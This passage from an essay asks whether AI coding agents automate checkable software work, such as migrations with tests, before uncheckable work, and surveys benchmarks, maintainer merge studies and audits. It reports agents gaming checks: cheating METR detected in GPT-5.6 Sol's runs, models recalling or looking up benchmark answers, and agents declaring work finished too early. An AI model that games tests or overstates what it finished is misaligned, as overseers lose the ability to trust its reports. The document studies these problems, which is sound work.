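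The checks are therefore about as strong as in a good migration, but the agent has to work out how to organize the program. The tests still divide the work into small pieces, as the commenter on Greenblatt's post said of reimplementation in general, so good results could be due to decomposability as well as to the checks.

Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it has used $1 to $10 of computing. Epoch AI let one agent work for 19 days on one of the largest programs, at a cost of $2,600. In its best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly speaking, the agent failed, because the best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and got one rare case wrong in a command for editing dates.

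At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, but none rebuilt a large one. Even the failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months.

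Small and large programs have the same kind of checks, so something else must explain why agents did so much worse on the large ones. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rule. If an agent fixes every failure it can see and gets each hidden test right 99.9% of the time, it has a 93% chance of passing all 68 hidden tests for a small program, but only a 51% chance of passing all 680 for a large one. But the scoring rule probably can't explain why no model solved a single large program. The agents also seem to have had trouble with size, or with the structure that large programs require, even though they could check their work at any time.

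Much stronger models have come out since June, so the launch scores probably understate what agents can do now. Epoch AI's updated leaderboard uses a harder test than the original. It leaves out the small programs and has agents rebuild 15 medium and large ones in two languages each, usually Go and the far less popular Ada. Agents get three attempts at each task, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The 19-day run would have exceeded the time limit. Comparing the Go and Ada results could show how much an agent's familiarity with a language matters when the checks stay the same.

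The models have probably seen these programs' original code in training, since it is public. If a model remembers the code, its task is closer to a migration than it appears. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization and found that agents had rebuilt some programs that showed none and failed on others that did. But it says it can't rule out that memorization helps a good deal.

### The same work with and without tests

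The agents in MirrorCode could run tests while they worked. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) set a very similar task but never showed the agents any tests. They had to rebuild 200 programs from documentation and a copy of each program that they could run but not read. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of them. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs.

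The difference between 56% and zero can't be credited to the visible tests, because too much else differs. ProgramBench includes enormous programs such as FFmpeg, which converts video, and the agents used far less computing on each program. Opus 4.7 used an average of $3.81 worth per program, about 1/66 of what it used on gotree.

The agents spent little even though they could have continued for longer. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but Opus 4.7 averaged only 93 model calls, so it seems to have usually stopped because it judged the program finished. It could have kept comparing its program with the original, which would have exposed many of the mistakes. Greenblatt's agents also tended to declare themselves finished too early. A visible test suite may help agents partly by showing them that they aren't done.

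Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran a much cleaner comparison on a small migration. They had agents move a data table from one web framework, React, to another, Angular. All the agents could read and run the original. Some could also run 222 tests and see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The researchers ran two agents, based on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, nine times each.

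| | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 |
|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 6 | 148 to 189 |
| Tests available and used | 11 | 221 or 222 |
| Tests available but never run | 1 | 161 |

This is close to the experiment that would separate the two roles of an old program, since the agents without the tests still had the original to copy. They got about 76% of the tested behaviors right on average, so the original accounts for most of the success. The agents with the tests built a table that did everything the tests covered. The agents without them could have tried harder to check their own work. They had instructions to compare it with the original, but they relied on small tests of their own that didn't click or type the way a user would. One agent considered testing the table in a real browser and decided against it.

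The tests also led some agents to put code in the wrong place. Ma and colleagues had asked for a reusable library, which other programmers could build into their own pages, but the tests ran on a demonstration page because a library does nothing visible by itself. In seven of the eleven runs that used the tests, the agent wrote at least one of four main features, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, leaving the library's own version unused or missing. One agent delivered no library at all. The agents without tests all delivered real libraries, though unfinished.

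The experiment covers only one component and 18 runs, and the agents with tests also got a ready-made display of the original, which may have helped them a little. But the effect on the score is so large and consistent that luck is unlikely to explain it. In the run where the agent ignored the tests, it scored about the same as the agents that had none, which suggests that the agents had to use the tests to benefit from them.

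### Messier tasks

The best-known early evidence about less tidy work comes from METR's time horizon study. Kwa and colleagues rated most of their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, limited resources, and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. The researchers also read 63 failed runs by two older models and noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information.

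Messiness only partly reflects how verifiable a task is. All the tasks were scored automatically, so the messiness affected the agent and not the people grading it. Novelty, too, fits the rival view at least as well as it fits the verifiability view.

Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks between 2019 and early 2025, which matters for the claim about order. If horizons on messy tasks are *k* times shorter and both kinds double every *d* months, messy tasks lag behind by

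$$\text{delay} = d \,\log_2 k$$

If time horizons for one kind of work are a quarter as long as for the other (an invented figure), that work is two doublings behind, or about 14 months at the study's doubling time of about seven months. The delay stays the same as long as both kinds of work improve at the same rate. Greenblatt's argument about training implies that the gap should widen. The study found no sign of that, but its data end just as developers were starting to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, which may have been too early for any widening to show.

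More recent studies give agents less tidy work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) turned the histories of 140 public Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each asking for a change in what the program does. The agent started every request in a new conversation, with the code it had left after the previous request. It could write and run its own tests, but the researchers kept theirs hidden and gave it no feedback.

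The ten agents tested include some of the strongest available, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When given one request at a time on sound code, they succeeded about 95% of the time. If mistakes were independent, the agents would complete 20 requests without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power), and they did so 39% of the time. In some other attempts, they made mistakes but fixed them by the end, so the finished project passed every test in 51% of attempts.

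An agent that built on a mistake it hadn't noticed failed the next request about twice as often. When the earlier work was correct, the agents' code was almost as good a base as the developers'. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that undetected mistakes were the agents' main problem and code quality mattered little.

They then told the agent after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave it one chance to repair its work. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the failed requests this way, and between a quarter and a half when told which test had failed. The repairs sometimes broke other things, so the share of chains with a broken test at some stage rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

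Here the same agents did the same work with and without an outside check, a comparison that the published migrations lack. The result supports the verifiability view, although eight points is a modest gain. The agents got an extra attempt along with the message, so the result doesn't isolate the value of the information. An agent that could run the hidden tests itself would probably gain more. The completion rate also doesn't measure how much human help the agents needed, which would matter to a team.

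Agents couldn't supply the missing check themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished piece of work was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This casts doubt on the idea that agents can vote on each other's work when there are no tests. Voting worked on the Towers of Hanoi, where each step is a single move, but these requests are much larger. The 53% result also makes the reviewing agents at Bun look less reliable.

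Another of their results fits the rival view better. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed 16% of the chains and none completed another 16%. If the agents had failed at random, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. Some requests are hard for every agent, much like the commenter's suggestion that some jobs contain a trap. All the chains had the same kind of hidden tests, so verifiability can't explain which ones the agents failed.

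Agents may also fail because they don't know what people want. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents took over existing projects and had to deliver changed requirements. With the full history of the project to work from, they delivered everything in 4.95% of cases. The researchers then gave them a correct statement of what the finished project should do:

| Check | History only | Correct target supplied |
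|---|---|---|
| The project builds | 59% | 96% |
| Old behavior still works | 51% | 91% |
| New behavior works | 6% | 9% |
| All three | 5% | 8% |

Machines can check every row, yet agents did about ten times better at keeping old behavior than at adding new behavior. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an agent that changes nothing in a working project would probably pass the tests of old behavior. Still, telling agents exactly what to build barely helped. Most of these failures seem to come from the difficulty of the changes themselves rather than from a lack of checks or instructions.

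Some software work has no test of the result. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about how large codebases behave, such as which sequence of retries a mail server goes through when a destination doesn't answer. An agent has to run the software to find out, but it has no test to check whether its written answer is right and complete. Engineers wrote the questions and a list of points that a good answer must cover. The best models met every requirement on about 30% of the questions. They scored just under 45% on the test-writing tasks, where an agent can at least run its tests and see whether they pass. This order matches what the verifiability view predicts, but the percentages depend heavily on how strict the graders are. Scale Labs also changed the test-writing tasks because newer models had started to look up the real projects' solutions online.

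### What researchers choose to study

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues base their claim that verifiability drives adoption largely on a count of their 92 studies. Twenty cover maintenance and 18 cover testing, both areas where running the software shows whether the agent succeeded, but only seven cover working out requirements and three cover design.

This pattern could come from what researchers publish, even if companies used agents equally in every phase. The review included only peer-reviewed studies that presented a working prototype, and it dropped nine papers at the last stage because they lacked one. A paper on an agent that fixes bugs is much easier to publish than one on an agent that helps a shop decide on its refund policy, because anyone can count the bugs fixed.

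Comparing the share of studies in each phase that took place in industry can reduce this bias. If requirements are hard to study because success is hard to measure, there should be fewer academic and industrial studies alike, and the industrial share should change less than the total.

| Phases | Studies | In industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, deployment, maintenance and coding | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
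| Requirements, design and project management | 13 | 2 | 15.4% |

By this measure, the phases with good automatic feedback have no advantage. The numbers are too small to show a disadvantage either, since one study more or less would reverse the order. The rows of the review's table add up to 14 industrial studies, but the listed total is 13. Testing stands out, with five industrial studies out of 18, but maintenance has only one out of 20. The count mostly reflects where researchers have been able to measure success.

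The review's better evidence is its account of how companies made agents usable. They tended to restrict what an agent could do and to add a pass/fail test after each stage. For example, one system for deciding whether car software is ready for release uses one agent to plan and another that can only choose from a fixed list of actions. These companies evidently thought checks were worth adding. But a fixed list of actions limits the damage an agent can do and doesn't show whether its decision was right, so it fits the view about responsibility at least as well as the one about verifiability.

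### What maintainers merge

Pull requests on public projects are the largest record of agents doing ordinary software work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) calculated how many of these pull requests maintainers merged for each type of change. The middle column of the table below is a rough judgment and doesn't come from the study.

| Type of change | What a machine can check | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
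| Chores, meaning routine upkeep | Whether the project still builds and passes its tests | 84.0% |
| Documentation | Very little | 82.1% |
| Features | Old behavior, and new behavior once someone writes tests | 66.1% |
| Performance | Speed, given a realistic workload | 55.4% |

If automatic checks determined which work agents automate first, documentation should be near the bottom of the list, because no compiler can detect that a manual describes the wrong refund rule. The study suggests that agents do better on well-structured tasks, but acknowledges that maintainers may just be less strict about documentation.

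*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) finds much the same order across five agents, with documentation and build changes ahead of features and bug fixes. It also covers refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), which is the closest of these types to migration because existing tests show whether the behavior has changed. If verifiability predicts the order, maintainers should merge a larger share of refactoring than of features. They merged 80% of the refactoring by OpenAI's Codex and a slightly larger share of its features. They merged between 48% and 65% of the refactoring by the other four agents.

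The order also varies with the kind of project. In *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026), maintainers of Android apps merged every change that adapted an app to another language or region, 88% of changes to the user interface and 75% of bug fixes. They merged a smaller share of features, refactorings and build changes. Among iOS apps, the type of change made little difference. Build changes have a high merge rate in one study and a low one in another, although a machine can check them in both.

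Comparing acceptance rates between studies is risky. GitHub Copilot's overall rate is 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation*, so the rate must depend a lot on which pull requests the researchers counted. The order of task types within each study is more trustworthy, but it needs to be compared with the order for human pull requests. Maintainers probably also merge people's documentation more readily than their features, in which case the order has little to do with what agents are good at. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. Many of the rejections in that study had nothing to do with correctness, such as when the project had moved on or the change was too complicated to deal with.

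Task size could also explain part of the order. A correction to a manual may be two lines long, while a feature can require changes to a dozen files. A fair test would compare changes of the same size, in the same projects, that differ in how well a machine can check them.

Performance work is a useful test case because speed is measurable, yet this work comes last in the order. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers had accepted between 53% and 69% of agents' performance fixes each month since May 2025. Maintainers decided quickly and usually gave no reason. In one case, the owner of a project that draws sound waves merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it, without a review or a comment. When the researchers ran some of the rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear.

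This suggests that people often skip a check they could run. It doesn't show that most performance fixes by agents are useless, because the accepted fixes may well have been better than the rejected ones. Performance work is less verifiable than it looks because the same code can run faster or slower from one minute to the next, so timing it properly takes a realistic workload and several repetitions.

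Some documentation is easy to verify even though no machine can check it, because a maintainer who knows the project can read a paragraph in a minute and see whether it's right. A mistake in it also does less harm than a bug that charges customers twice. The order in which maintainers merge agents' work matches how easily a person can judge a change and how much harm a mistake would do more closely than it matches the strength of the automatic checks.

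## Does passing the checks mean the work is acceptable?

When a maintainer rejects code that passed every test, the tests may have missed a mistake, or the maintainer may object to something tests don't measure, such as poor readability. Tests also fail some code that a maintainer would have merged, which is called a false rejection.

### Retries with an imperfect checker

Suppose an agent attempts the Java upgrade of the payment service and gets it right with probability *p*. The tests pass every correct upgrade, but they also pass a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The probability that an upgrade is right, given that it passed, is

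$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If *p* is 0.2 and the agent attempts 100 upgrades, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. With *f* = 0.05, the tests accept the 20 right ones and 4 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted upgrades are right. With *f* = 0.3, they accept 24 wrong ones, and 45% of the accepted upgrades are right.

More retries can't repair this. The agent stops at the first upgrade that passes, and that upgrade is no more likely to be right on the tenth attempt than on the first. Extra attempts only make it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a general formula for success with an imperfect checker. In this case, it says that the chance of ending up with a correct upgrade after *N* attempts is

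$$S_N = \frac{p}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = p + (1-p)f$$

where *s* is the chance that a single attempt passes. For an agent that is right 20% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 47% | 37% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% | 45% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 83% | 45% |

Retries can make accepted work less reliable when some jobs are harder than others. Suppose again that the agent has a 40% chance on half of the jobs and none on the other half, but now with *f* = 0.05. After one attempt per job, 83% of the accepted results are right. After up to ten attempts per job, only 66% are right, because by then the tests have passed a wrong answer on many of the impossible jobs. With unlimited attempts, the tests eventually pass an answer on every job, and 47% of the accepted results are right.

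Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often code that passes its tests is still wrong, using short programming exercises. They let models retry until their code passed the exercises' ordinary tests, then checked the accepted answers with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' accepted answers were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong answers carried any penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. The models are old, but the argument about retries doesn't depend on the model.

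An agent that corrects its work between attempts can do better than this, but it learns only about the mistakes that the tests reveal.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems convinced at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable if it multiplies the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

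### How often do tests pass wrong code?

Researchers rarely know *f*, because they would have to collect the wrong answers and count how many passed. They can more easily measure the share of passing answers that are wrong, and several groups have done so for the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor took each patch (a proposed change to the code) that passed and tried to write a new test that the patch failed and the original human repair passed. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of these patches.

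*SWE-ABS* (2026) also strengthened the benchmark's tests. Some of the old tests never ran the code that the patch affected, and others ran it but did not check its behavior thoroughly enough. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones, or about 20%.

Some of the rejected patches may have been fine. A bug can have several good repairs, and a test that compares a patch with only one of them may reject it for a harmless difference. *SWE-ABS* found new tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them. This kind of comparison suits migrations better than bug fixes, because migrated code is supposed to behave like the original.

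More thorough tests miss fewer mistakes. Only four of 216 passing answers to programming-contest problems failed when *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted them to the contest site's own judge, which runs a fuller set of tests.

None of these percentages is *f*. If an agent is right 60% of the time (an invented figure) and 26.8% of its passing patches are wrong, then about 55% of its wrong patches must have passed the tests.

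The formula also implies that accepted work becomes more reliable as agents improve, even if the tests stay the same. With *f* = 0.3, an accepted upgrade is right 45% of the time when *p* is 0.2, but 97% of the time when *p* is 0.9. The actual gain is probably smaller, because Iyengar found on three sets of programming problems that wrong answers from stronger models were more likely to pass.

### When tests reject good work

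False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances, because an agent can try again until a good answer passes. But retrying doesn't help if the tests require something that nobody told the agent about, because then every reasonable answer fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

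- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One set of tests came from a repair of three separate bugs, but the description mentioned only one.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

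OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so they were not a random sample of the 500. If none of the other problems were flawed, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be. The selection also made OpenAI more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient.

Overly strict tests can also reward memory. The tasks are all public, and OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software, which contained the setting that the tests required. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

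OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer tasks, but retracted this in July after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noice in coding evaluations*, an automated screening first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

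This audit found that some tests were too strict, while others covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents considered it the main flaw in 4.1%. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have done so by guessing what the tests required, remembering the answer, or submitting an incomplete repair that the tests didn't detect.

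Migrations are less prone to hidden requirements of this sort. The old program passes its own tests, so an agent that can read the program can work out what the tests require. Tests can still be too strict. They may depend on internal parts that the new version has good reason to drop, and one of Bun's tests failed the new version because it handled a file that the old version couldn't.

### What maintainers think of passing code

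In March 2026, METR published a study that compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of maintainers. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and, if not, gave the main reason.

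The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, without being told which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the results to make 68% a perfect score. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain because a sample of 47 is compatible with anything from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

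The rejections fell into three main groups:

- The patch did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own.
- The patch broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false acceptances in the ordinary sense, because better tests could have caught many of them. The third concerns something the tests aren't designed to measure. Claude 4 Opus had fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but more that failed only on code quality, so its merge rate was hardly higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models by the maintainers' standards.

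METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The exact figures are unreliable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests considerably overstate the horizon.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tools, though METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The merge rate appeared to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but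 METR considers this only weak evidence. Much stronger models have come out since then and may well do better.

METR's study also seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on false rejections. Maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found good ones for only one of 27 problems. However, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The studies also differ because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a good solution, while METR's maintainers looked for good solutions that the tests had rejected.

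In METR's earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results and considered none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the 1.3 hours per task that the original programmers had taken. Missing tests, poor documentation and formatting problems were about as common in the passing results as in the failing ones. Four passing results are weak evidence, but they suggest that passing the tests is a poor indicator of test coverage, documentation and formatting.

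Evidence from code that people did merge is more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that no agent's code needed measurably more later changes per line than human code. Maintainers reverted OpenAI Codex's changes about half as often as human changes, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. But maintainers had already rejected the code they disliked, and 90 days is a short time to find out whether a design was a mistake.

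Maintainers also approve bad work. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 performance fixes that maintainers had merged and found that 18 delivered a real improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. A maintainer's decision is therefore another imperfect check. It covers more of what matters than a test suite does but is less consistent, as the 68% for human patches shows.

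### Cheating and measured time horizons

So far, *f* has been a fixed number, as if an agent's mistakes landed at random and some of them happened to get past the tests. But an agent may also look for a way to pass without doing the job. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

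| How METR counts the detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its work are the same in every row. A fully automatic evaluation that accepted every pass would have reported the figure in the last row. Leaving the attempts out also affects the result, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon.

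The usual rule's estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed any cheating, or too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models mainly on the model's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI provided.

A test suite's past record may not predict how well it will catch mistakes in the future. Tests that caught most of a careless agent's mistakes could catch far fewer from an agent that looks for gaps in them.

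### Is checking really easier than doing?

Wei claims only that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. P versus NP, an open question in computer science, can't show that checking is easier in general, though people often cite it as support for that broader claim. The question is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts think the answer is no, but the question concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

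Critics of the broader claim point to a case where checking is harder than writing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the programmer needs only one program that works, while the checker must handle any program submitted.

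Ordinary software has to work for every input, but tests try only a limited number of them. A test suite for a new payment service, for example, can't try every possible payment. Security is even harder to check. A programmer can stick to simple methods that are known to be safe, while someone checking unfamiliar code has to rule out every attack. Many websites let visitors post simple formatted text but not full web code because it is hard to be sure that web code is harmless.

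One reply is that the owner of a project doesn't have to judge every possible program, because she can refuse anything she can't follow and ask for a version that is easier to check. Sumner did something similar at Bun when he asked for a line-by-line translation and rejected long justifications for workarounds. The reply seems right for much ordinary work, though the owner may reject the best solution because it is harder to check.

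Another reply is that a flaw that is hard to find can still be easy to confirm. A reviewer may never notice that two refunds made at the same moment pay the customer twice, but once someone points this out, she can check by running the two refunds. AI systems could then search for flaws and leave people to confirm them. Critics answer that fixing every flaw anyone has found doesn't show that none are left. They add that people would mostly not know about flaws that were nearly impossible to recognize, so the lack of known examples proves little. Defenders reply that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a successful attack proves that the flaw is real. In their view, when people have written programs to hide malicious behavior, that behavior is usually easy to recognize once someone explains the trick.

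Defenders also argue that a check can be useful without catching everything. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 recorded payments through both versions of the service and finds no differences. If the new version got 3 payments in 10,000 wrong, this test would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error. The owners can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.03%, as long as future payments resemble the recorded ones. A shop that handles 10,000 payments a day could still get up to three wrong each day, which many businesses could accept. The test protects much less against a thief, who would look for the payments that go wrong.

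A mathematical proof can cover every input. In *SWE-Proof*, agents wrote down what a repair should do before making it. The auditor's extra tests lowered their average pass rate by 27 percentage points when they used structured prose, but by only 0.1 points when they used a formal specification, which is precise enough for a machine to check code against. But a proof shows only that the code matches the specification. Someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what people want, and writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

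The critics are right that checking isn't easier in general, but the defenders' replies are good enough for a lot of everyday software, where most mistakes are accidental and the owners can tolerate a few. The replies work less well when one missed error would be a disaster or when an agent has been looking for weaknesses in the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the second already happens.

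### What a migration inherits

A migration avoids some of these difficulties because people have already judged the old program. If customers have paid through the service for ten years, the owners know it is useful. An upgrade that behaves the same way will be useful too, so nobody has to judge that again.

| Quality | Java upgrade | Installments |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The old version shows what it should be | The company has to decide |
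| Speed | The old version provides a target | The company has to choose a target |
| Design | Mostly inherited, except where an old part has no equivalent | New |
| Maintainability | Mostly inherited if the agent changes little | New code that someone has to read and judge |
| Fitness for purpose | Inherited, unless needs have changed | Uncertain until customers use it |

The more a migration changes the code, the fewer earlier judgments of its quality still apply. A translation into another programming language can keep the behavior and overall design, but people have to judge again whether the code is maintainable. The old team can find its way around a line-by-line translation, but programmers who know only the new language may find it strange. Those programmers will prefer code that the agent has reorganized to suit the new language, but that code is harder to compare with the original.

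Some migrations also require new design. In the data-table migration that Ma and colleagues studied, the old table showed how sorting should work, but the tests couldn't detect whether an agent had implemented sorting in the library or on the demonstration page.

METR's merge rates may be too pessimistic for simple upgrades. The maintainers in its study judged repairs, which all needed some new code. The original human patches for those repairs changed about 17 lines on average. In an upgrade, the maintainers have already accepted most of the lines. If that makes the work more acceptable, maintainers are likely to merge a larger share of test-passing upgrades than of test-passing features by the same agent on the same project.

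Fitness for purpose is the easiest of these qualities to take for granted. A shop's old service may contain a refund rule for a type of gift card the shop stopped selling years ago. An agent rewriting the service can reproduce the rule and pass every comparison with the old version, but only someone who knows the business can say that the shop should delete the rule.

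## Does success on checkable work carry over to research and organizational tasks?

An agent that can upgrade the payment service without help may still be useless for deciding whether the shop should offer installments. This gap could close in two ways. Practice on code and mathematics may make a model better at work that nobody can score, an effect researchers call transfer. Or people may build checkers for that work, for example by having a second model grade it or by translating an argument into a form that a computer can verify.

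If skill at checkable work transfers to research and organizational tasks, agents will get better at work that remains uncheckable, and verifiability will become a poorer guide to what they automate next. Verifiability would still predict automation if the improvement came from new checkers for these tasks, but a forecaster would have to predict which checkers people will manage to build.

### From olympiad proofs to other work

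In 2025, an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, within the contest's time limits and without tools. The problems require proofs, which run to several pages and have no answer key in the usual sense. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former medalists gave the proofs 35 of 42 points. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI, and that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those" for training.

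OpenAI said it had built the model for reasoning in general, not for the olympiad. One of its researchers added that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train the company's ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. If that account is complete, this is a good example of transfer.

But OpenAI did not say how it trained the model. Kim suspects that the company had a model grade written proofs by comparing them with experts' proofs. If so, the result belongs to the second route. Olympiad proofs also closely resemble the mathematics problems that developers can score. In an interview with Scientific American, one of the OpenAI researchers predicted that the tasks that matter for more general AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not". Even on the team's internal test, one of the researchers graded the proofs himself.

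A better test of transfer would give the same model both checkable and uncheckable research. Two studies from summer 2026 come close because both used Claude Opus 4.8.

### Research with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to retrain small language models that misbehave. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers can already measure, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, making up facts, or being tricked into obeying a harmful request.

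For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it before testing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the result to all five agents.

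The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of the two shares' product, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on one and none on the other scores zero. An ordinary average would give it 40%. Chen and colleagues chose this measure so that an agent could not win by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

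For all ten kinds of misbehavior, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models. They did better than no training in almost every condition of Petri, an audit that uses one AI model to try to provoke misbehavior in another.

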